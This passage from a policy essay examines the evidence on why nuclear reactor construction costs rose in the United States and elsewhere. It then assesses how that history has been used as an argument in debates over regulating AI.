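South Korea's first commercial reactor, an imported Westinghouse design begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. By Pielke's account, costs then fell for 25 years, to $1,690 for two reactors begun in 1997. The larger reactors that followed cost between $1,762 and $2,061 and took up to 79 months to build instead of 50 to 58, partly because of a scandal over the certification of parts. Still, the latest reactors in the data cost about 40 per cent less than the first.

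Koomey and colleagues point out that the Korean figures come from the utility that built the plants and that nobody has audited them independently. South Korea was also the only one of the seven countries where they found a decline in costs in the modern era. Japan's record is less clear. Its costs fell to between $1,300 and $2,400 per kilowatt for reactors begun in the 1970s, then rose to between $2,200 and $5,700 from the 1980s on.

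Liu, He and colleagues (2025) report in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* that China's costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since, while American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s and French costs at least doubled. They give most of the credit to Chinese manufacturers, who gradually replaced foreign suppliers, first of simple components and later of reactor cores. Some Chinese-made parts, such as charging pumps and ring cranes, cost half as much as imported ones. They also credit stable regulation, cheap loans to state-owned companies, guaranteed electricity prices and a growing market. Chinese builders usually take five or six years to build a reactor, about half as long as French and American builders.

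After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, China sped up its adoption of advanced safety features, and costs there did not escalate as they had in the United States. This is evidence that a country can require safer reactors without such an escalation, and it is evidence against Grubler's view that nuclear technology inherently tends to get more expensive.

The South Korean and Chinese experience is much weaker evidence about what American rules cost. Both countries combined steady rules with a small number of state-backed builders, repeated designs and reliable demand, and nobody can separate those influences with so few countries. Wages and exchange rates also differ, and Liu and colleagues advise caution in comparing cost levels across borders. In *What Can the U.S. Learn from Chinese Nuclear Deployment?*, the Breakthrough Institute considers America unlikely to be able to repeat China's direct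 public financing and low construction wages, but thinks it could repeat China's predictable licensing. China also began its first large plant with French technology in 1987, after most of the tightening that Cohen described, so its record shows only what happened to costs afterward and contains no earlier, cheaper plants to compare.

### What became more expensive

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) first examined the overnight costs of 107 American reactors. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total capacity doubled, whereas planners usually assume that they fall by 1 to 10 per cent with each doubling. Because an industry average might hide savings within a single design, the researchers also looked separately at the four most widely installed reactor designs. The first plant was the cheapest in three of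 them and among the cheapest in the fourth.

This finding is evidence against the view that repetition alone brings costs down. It does not refute the case for standard plants, because the plants shared a reactor model but the buildings and systems around it varied from site to site.

They then compared 61 items in the EEDB's 1976 and 1987 cost estimates for one Westinghouse reactor design. This comparison is the source of the finding IFP cites, that indirect costs made up 72 per cent of the increase. But an indirect cost is not always a regulatory one. The time an engineer spends redrawing a pipe appears under the same heading whether the NRC changed a rule or the first drawing was wrong.

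The engineers who compiled the database gave their own explanation when they last updated it, in 1988: the spread of safety rules and codes, the way owners and designers reacted to them, rework, extreme precision in analyses, managers preoccupied with inspectors, and poor morale, which they thought resulted from all the rest. Their explanation is close to Cohen's, and they had priced the plants item by item, but they did not say how much each cause had contributed.

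Labour productivity fell sharply over the same years. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that between 1976 and 1987 the amount of steel crews installed per hour of work fell by about 40 per cent, and the amount of concrete by about 50 per cent. The steepest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island. Productivity in American construction generally was falling too, but nuclear productivity fell five to six times faster, so the decline was mostly specific to the nuclear industry. In interviews from the period, craft workers said they were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours because they were waiting for materials and tools, working in overcrowded spaces, or held up by crews from other trades. Changing rules caused some of these delays, but a lack of tools is more often the result of poor management.

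Productivity has not recovered. At the two American projects of the 2010s, Vogtle in Georgia and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume. The two new Vogtle reactors cost about $35 billion. In Pielke's summary of a Department of Energy report, the causes are components that failed their tests, late deliveries, engineering that was unfinished when construction began, and a workforce that had not built a reactor for thirty years. The summary does not list a change of safety rules during construction as a cause.

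### The 30 per cent figure

Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimated the effect of safety regulation directly, but only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They broke its direct cost down into the quantity and price of each material and the wages and hours needed to install it. They then calculated how much each of these had added to the cost between 1976 and 2017, and assigned every change to a likely cause. They attributed roughly 30 per cent of the increase to what they call safety-related process interference, meaning work slowed by inspectors, supervision and quality control on site. They attributed about another 30 per cent to research and development, which includes the redesign of the building, and most of the remainder to a decline in crews' performance for other reasons, such as low morale.

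The 30 per cent figure does not apply to a whole plant. It leaves out indirect costs, and the building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 per cent of total plant costs in 1976 and 1987. The figure also provides little evidence about Cohen's period, since four-fifths of the increase came after 1987. That later increase happened mainly because Westinghouse adopted a new containment with a steel shell five times as thick.

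On the other hand, the figure probably understates the full effect of safety policy on the building's cost. The study counts the cost of the new containment as research, even though the containment was part of a cooling system that Westinghouse designed to work without operators in an emergency. It also counts as research some of the time crews lost to stricter quality-assurance standards. Eash-Gates and colleagues acknowledge that regulation may also have hurt morale indirectly.

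### Who caused the overruns

Cohen noticed that some builders did far better than others under the same federal rules, and attributed the gap to turbulence and the "human factor." Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much of that gap each party to a project accounted for in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*. They compared the EEDB's two model reactors for 1987, a best-experience plant and a median-experience plant. They call the first "Better Experience" because it represents a small group of low-cost projects, not the single cheapest. It had an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and took 72 months to build, while the median-experience plant had an overnight cost of $2.53 billion and took 98 months. With interest added, the difference came to $1.31 billion.

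In their model, rework caused 48 per cent of the extra cost, low productivity 30 per cent, interest 18 per cent and late deliveries 4 per cent. They then assigned each of these to whoever had caused it:

| Party | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Design and management | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

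Most of the regulator's share is what remained after Forsyth and colleagues had accounted for other causes. They assumed that crews at the median plant were 75 per cent as productive as those at the better one, a figure they took from Vogtle in 2020–21. They then calculated that the model needed a rework factor of 1.327 to reach the median plant's cost. On a scale of competence from 0 to 2, they rated the engineering firm at 1.0 and the builders at 1.5, which explained factors of 1.127 and 1.063. Dividing those out leaves 1.107, which they put down to designs that were incomplete when construction started. They attributed all of it to the regulator because the NRC ordered so many design changes in those years, but they concede that the designers would have caused some of it.

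The answer therefore depends heavily on the ratings, and Forsyth and colleagues call the whole analysis a "stylized exercise." By a rough calculation not in the paper, rating the engineering firm at 1.5 instead of 1.0 would raise the regulator's share to about 35 per cent, and rating it at 0.5 would cut the share to about 11 per cent. The paper gives a similar example, in which lowering the builders' rating to 1.0 raises their share from 26 to 38 per cent. For lost working time, Forsyth and colleagues had better evidence, a 1980 survey of workers at eleven nuclear projects, but they still had to guess how to split the blame, and they took the midpoint of each party's possible share. They also used an interest rate of 4 per cent, well below the rates of the 1980s, which understates the cost of delay.

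Even with perfect ratings, the model could not show what regulation cost overall. Both plants were to enter service in 1987 under the same federal rules, so the cheaper plant's cost already includes meeting the standing requirements. The regulator's 22 per cent, about $290 million per plant, is an estimate of the extra cost of rule changes during construction, which Cohen called turbulence. What he called ratcheting is the difference in cost between a plant designed to the rules of 1970 and one designed to the rules of 1980. The model does not measure that difference, and Eash-Gates and colleagues, whose cost accounts start in 1976, could capture only the later part of it.

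### Looser rules since 2025

The NRC has relaxed its approach before. In 2000, after a senator threatened to cut its budget by a third, it began to grade problems at operating plants by their importance for safety instead of enforcing every rule with equal rigour, according to Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues (2026) in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*. The present effort goes much further. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, required the commission to revise all its regulations within 18 months, and more than 25 rulemakings followed. The first major change to the reactor rules under the order came in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). It lets applicants rely on test data from military and Energy Department reactors, though they must still meet all the NRC's requirements. A second rule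 that month is meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year, and in November the commission limited its advisory committee's reviews to new or important safety questions, as Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports. These three rules speed up licensing but leave reactor standards largely unchanged. Deeper changes may come from a review of the radiation limits that rest on the linear no-threshold model, and from a 553-page overhaul that the NRC proposed in July, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls potentially the most consequential in a generation. Loosening rules can also unsettle builders. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Nuclear power's new rule book*, warn that so many legal changes at once are overwhelming the NRC, and that courts may overturn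 licences it grants under its own reading of the new law.

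## How the nuclear story entered the debate on AI regulation

Cohen's argument entered the AI debate largely without being credited to him. In the early 2020s, writers in progress studies revived the history of reactor costs and drew from it a general account of how regulators behave. Others then applied that account to AI.

### From reactor costs to a theory of regulators

Brian Potter, an engineer and author, wrote the 2023 article on reactor costs for IFP. He mentions neither Cohen nor AI, but his figures come from the same firm as Cohen's, United Engineers and Constructors, and cover the same years. Between 1976 and 1988, labour costs rose by 18.7 per cent a year and material costs by 7.7 per cent, while inflation was 5.5 per cent. By a rough calculation, labour costs rose to about four times their starting level after inflation, and material costs to about 1.3 times. These rates fit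 Cohen's median-experience plant. Potter leaves out the best-experience plant, which cost far less under the same federal rules and is the database's best evidence that something besides the rules drove costs up.

Potter also writes that regulation explains at least 30 per cent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1988. The finding he relies on covers only the direct cost of the containment building, over a period ending in 2017. MIT's own account of the research, *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S*, is more cautious and treats safety rules as one of many factors. Potter's article also includes a more relevant figure, from a 1980 study that attributed a 176 per cent increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation.

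His conclusions are milder than the story later writers tell. He accepts that some rules dealt with dangers the early designers had missed, and he doubts that better regulation would make reactors cheap. The US Navy has built about 500 reactor cores, reuses its designs and settles requirements early. Even so, a 1961 naval study estimated that a nuclear surface ship would cost about 1.5 times as much as an oil-fired one. American reactors might have remained expensive even under a steadier regulator.

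Two years before Potter, Jason Crawford, who writes the progress-studies blog The Roots of Progress, summarised Jack Devanney's book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (Crawford, 2021). Devanney's company is developing a reactor for Indonesia. The summary includes the sentence "regulation is a ratchet" but doesn't mention Cohen. Devanney argues that the NRC has an incentive to delay, because it gets no credit for a plant it approves, takes the blame for any problem, and charges companies almost $300 an hour to review their applications.

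Devanney also blames the rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). If "reasonable" means whatever the industry can afford, every saving lets the regulator ask for more, and nuclear power can never become cheaper than its competitors. But IFP points out that every other country and the US Navy have adopted ALARA too, so it can't be the only reason for high American costs.

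Crawford (2023) extended the explanation to other regulators. After a patient died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins in 1998, a federal official shut down research there and at about a dozen other centres, and hospitals' ethics boards became far more cautious. A supervisor at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed that a new form of insulin was safe and effective but refused to approve it after only four months, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Crawford calls the NRC a clear case of the same one-sided incentives. He blames reactor costs mainly on "a turbulent and rapidly escalating regulatory environment." The phrase is close to Cohen's wording, but Crawford cites Potter and Devanney.

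The essay addresses AI only by pointing to Crawford's comments elsewhere about legal liability. He objects to one kind of regulation, in which an agency must review and approve something before anyone may use it. As an alternative, he describes American factories in the early twentieth century, where a new law made employers pay for injuries and injury rates fell by about 90 per cent.

### The comparison with AI

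Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), comes closer to connecting the two subjects. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he claims that opponents of nuclear power invented the precautionary principle to stop reactors. Under this principle, society should hold back a technology until someone shows it is safe. He also claims that slowing AI will lead to deaths. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his list of "bad ideas," which includes the precautionary principle, "existential risk" and "tech ethics."

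In a16z's public conversation *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), Andreessen blamed the NRC for the reactors America never built. He wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so a drug designed by AI would still need FDA approval. He used both nuclear power and AI as examples of how regulation holds back growth, but did not argue that an AI regulator would follow the same course as the NRC. Another a16z article recommends Potter's essay but dates the dramatic rise in nuclear costs to the 1980s, after Three Mile Island, although costs had been climbing steeply well before the accident.

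J. Storrs Hall, who wrote *Where Is My Flying Car?*, makes a different comparison in Eric Jorgenson's interview *The Next Industrial Revolution w/ J. Storrs Hall*. He blames regulation and hostility to energy use for nuclear power developing more slowly than AI, and considers the NRC one of the most troublesome agencies. He is hopeful about AI itself because he thinks people who can teach a machine language can probably teach it ethics too.

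*The Enemies of Progress* openly compares the nuclear and AI debates. One passage seems to describe AI safety campaigners, attacking well-funded activists who want to destroy a young scientific field over imaginary doomsday scenarios, but then identifies its target as the anti-nuclear movement. It says these "nuclear Doomers" promised sensible guardrails when Congress created the NRC in 1974 and got what amounted to a fifty-year ban. The 1974 date weakens this account, because the rules had been multiplying since 1971 under an agency whose job included promoting reactors.

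The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) takes the AEC and NRC as a warning against putting all AI under a single agency. Governments regulated the use of electricity separately in toasters, houses and aeroplanes rather than creating a Department of Electricity to write one code for them all, and the article recommends the same approach for AI. It also warns against regulating too lightly, citing the tax breaks that Congress gave online shops in the 1990s.

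The case against a general AI department is reasonable, but reactor costs are poor evidence for that case. The Atomic Energy Commission was just as centralised in the 1960s, when utilities were ordering dozens of reactors. Divided authority later caused some of the worst delays, as when a county held up the Shoreham plant and a governor held up Seabrook.

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026), a former chief scientist of BP, compares AI with nuclear weapons and makes no use of reactor costs. Inspectors can find enrichment plants and count uranium, but anyone can copy a model in seconds, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like a data centre forecasting the weather. He concludes that governments can't prevent the development of capable AI and should aim for transparency and resilience. He objects that rules on AI development would achieve too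 little, whereas people use the reactor story to warn that safety rules can be excessive.

### The warning as an argument

To get from reactors to AI, the warning needs several premises:

1. Public fear, more than evidence of harm, leads governments to write safety rules.
2. People blame regulators for accidents but not for benefits that never arrive.
3. Rules therefore accumulate, and regulators rarely withdraw them.
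4. Costs rise until the technology stalls.
5. AI would go the same way.

IFP gives a good example of public fear blocking deregulation. The NRC once proposed to stop regulating materials that exposed no individual to more than 1 millirem of radiation a year. The average American receives about 620. Citizens demanded that the commissioners resign or face criminal charges, five states banned such waste from their landfills, and the commission dropped the proposal. The episode supports the claim that rules are hard to remove, but it doesn't fit Crawford's explanation well, because the regulator wanted to loosen a rule and the public stopped it.

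Crawford mentions exceptions to the ratchet. Building codes and restaurant inspections seem to have made people safer without ruining builders or restaurants, and he asks why. The NRC's recent relaxation is another, though it came half a century too late to help the reactors that utilities cancelled.

The claim about blame is the hardest to apply to AI. A household can't tell whether its electricity came from a reactor or a coal plant, so few people noticed when reactors weren't built. Koonin expects AI to have defenders everywhere, including oncologists, farmers, teachers and software developers, and thinks no government could hold it back for long against their wishes. American policy has so far supported his view. In 2026 President Trump withdrew an ambitious draft order on AI, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership, and signed a weaker one.

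In AI debates, this history is often reduced to the slogan that over-regulation killed nuclear power and must not do the same to AI. Regulation was one large cause of the stall, but slow demand, expensive borrowing and poor management also contributed. The slogan also presents a claim about the 1970s as a remedy, though removing a rule today would not bring back the experienced crews and suppliers the industry has since lost.

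### The same history as a reason for hope

Jeffrey Heninger drew the opposite lesson in 2023. In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, published by AI Impacts, he asks the reader to imagine telling someone in 1978 that America would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might expect a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, the NRC tightened its rules until reactors were no longer profitable, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Heninger takes the idea of a ratchet from a 2019 law review article by Mark Lee and doesn't cite Cohen.

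Heninger was answering people who thought that stopping AI would itself be a disaster. The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent. Without AI, he saw a chance of more than 50 per cent that within a century humanity would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela." Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. Heninger replied that ordinary institutions have held back other technologies, including geoengineering research and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. He conceded that bans can fail, as when the Soviet Union signed treaties against biological weapons and went on developing them.

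Barnett accepted that a regulatory ratchet within existing institutions might hold AI back for 50 years, but thought a pause of 1,000 years would need something more dramatic. Heninger agreed that history offers little evidence about so long a period, but he doubted that a police state would last longer, since any institution survives only if each generation persuades the next to keep it.

Heninger and the people who warn against regulation both rely on the claim that rules stopped reactors, so evidence for other causes weakens both arguments. They differ over whether stopping reactors was bad. The halt was also American, while China kept building reactors and lowered its costs. Heninger answers that countries still building reactors use types developed before 1970, and that regulation can prevent invention more easily than copying. His argument therefore works for AI only if developers outside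 the regulated countries mostly follow the leaders and would slow down without them.

Other critics reject the premise that the nuclear rules were excessive. Technology companies want reactors to power their data centres, and AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) opposes the resulting efforts to weaken nuclear oversight. In it, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that governments are using a supposed AI arms race to justify making regulators less independent. They expect this to skew the weighing of costs against benefits and expose the public to more radiation risk. Political pressure can loosen rules as well as tighten them, and neither kind of change is evidence about safety. Their argument doesn't settle whether the rules of the 1970s were worth their cost.

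### How far the mechanisms match

A reactor tied up borrowed money for years before it earned anything, so every delay was expensive. AI developers train a model in months and earn money from earlier models in the meantime. They also borrow to build data centres, but a data centre can run existing models while a new model waits for approval. A delay mainly puts their lead over competitors at risk.

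That lead may be short. Chinese companies already produce models close to the most advanced ones, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, and Koonin adds that anyone can download capable open models for free. A long safety review could use up much of an American company's lead.

Utilities never faced this kind of competition, because reactors, unlike AI models, cannot be downloaded from China. If the United States paused and China did not, LawAI warns, Chinese models would catch up with American ones and eventually pass them. American rules are therefore less likely to stall AI as a whole than to move it elsewhere, which would hurt American companies and undermine Heninger's hopes. His best reply is that a small number of governments could slow everyone if they agreed, because only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of chip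 production.

AI policy has changed often, much like the regulatory turbulence Cohen described. Koonin lists a federal order on AI standards in 2023, its repeal in January 2025, an order against state AI laws that December, and a voluntary testing scheme in June 2026. Federal policy has thus been turbulent without ratcheting. State policy looks more like Cohen's account, with new safety laws in force in California and New York and some 370 AI measures introduced in 2026.

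Rule changes partway through a project should usually cost an AI developer less than a reactor builder. In 2009 the NRC required Westinghouse to redesign its new reactor's containment to withstand an aircraft strike, seven years after the company had applied for approval. IFP reports that people blame the change for delays at both Vogtle and V.C. Summer. An AI company can often meet a new requirement by running another test or adding a filter to a finished model. A new rule about training data would cost more, since it might force the company to retrain the model.

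The largest difference between reactors and AI models is that models can be copied. Reactor builders had to work out how to meet a new rule at each site, but a developer that makes one model comply can run any number of copies at no further compliance cost. Because that cost is mostly fixed, it is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one.

The size of that expense is unclear, and there seems to be no AI equivalent of the EEDB. Impressions of the expense differ widely in the argument over California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought the bill would only formalise what it and its competitors already did. An analyst for a technology trade group called the bill a "compliance minefield" that punished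 missing paperwork instead of harm.

The comparison fits best where a rule requires approval before operation. Some proposals would require a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and Koonin reports that senior economic advisers in the Trump administration have argued for releasing such models only after they are shown to be safe. The president's order of June 2026 explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Under an approval rule, a developer would already have spent most of the money when it applied, as a utility has when it applies for an operating licence.

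In the 1990s the NRC tried to repair its licensing system by replacing the two-step procedure with a single licence for a complete design. But IFP reports that builders at Vogtle and V.C. Summer then needed several extra approvals for any departure from that design. A licensing law for AI could reproduce this problem if it required fresh approval for every revision, because AI companies revise their models frequently after release. The burden would be much lighter if only major new models needed approval.

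Another proposal, less like nuclear licensing, is for government examiners to supervise AI companies continuously, much as they supervise banks. Koonin sees merit in the idea. Instead of requiring approval before release, he would have companies keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and share them confidentially with a government body. He warns that such paperwork can become a bureaucratic labyrinth, a problem familiar to crews at Diablo Canyon. He also points out that a bank needs its charter and deposit insurance, whereas an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its models. A utility serving Long Island couldn't move away to escape regulation, because its customers were there.

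Finally, the possible harms differ in size. Cohen could compare estimated deaths from meltdowns and from coal smoke, which let him argue that reactor rules led to deaths. Devanney expects a reactor accident about once in 3,000 years of operation and wants the public to accept it as it accepts air crashes, which are rare, limited and possible to learn from. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. The Spectator Australia considers fears of a malevolent superintelligence closer to science fiction than to science. If that is right, Cohen's reasoning applies to AI fairly well. If Alexander's 20 per cent is nearer the truth, a rule that cut the risk by even one percentage point would be worth far more than any reactor rule, and Crawford's liability law would be little help because nobody would survive the worst accident to sue or be sued.
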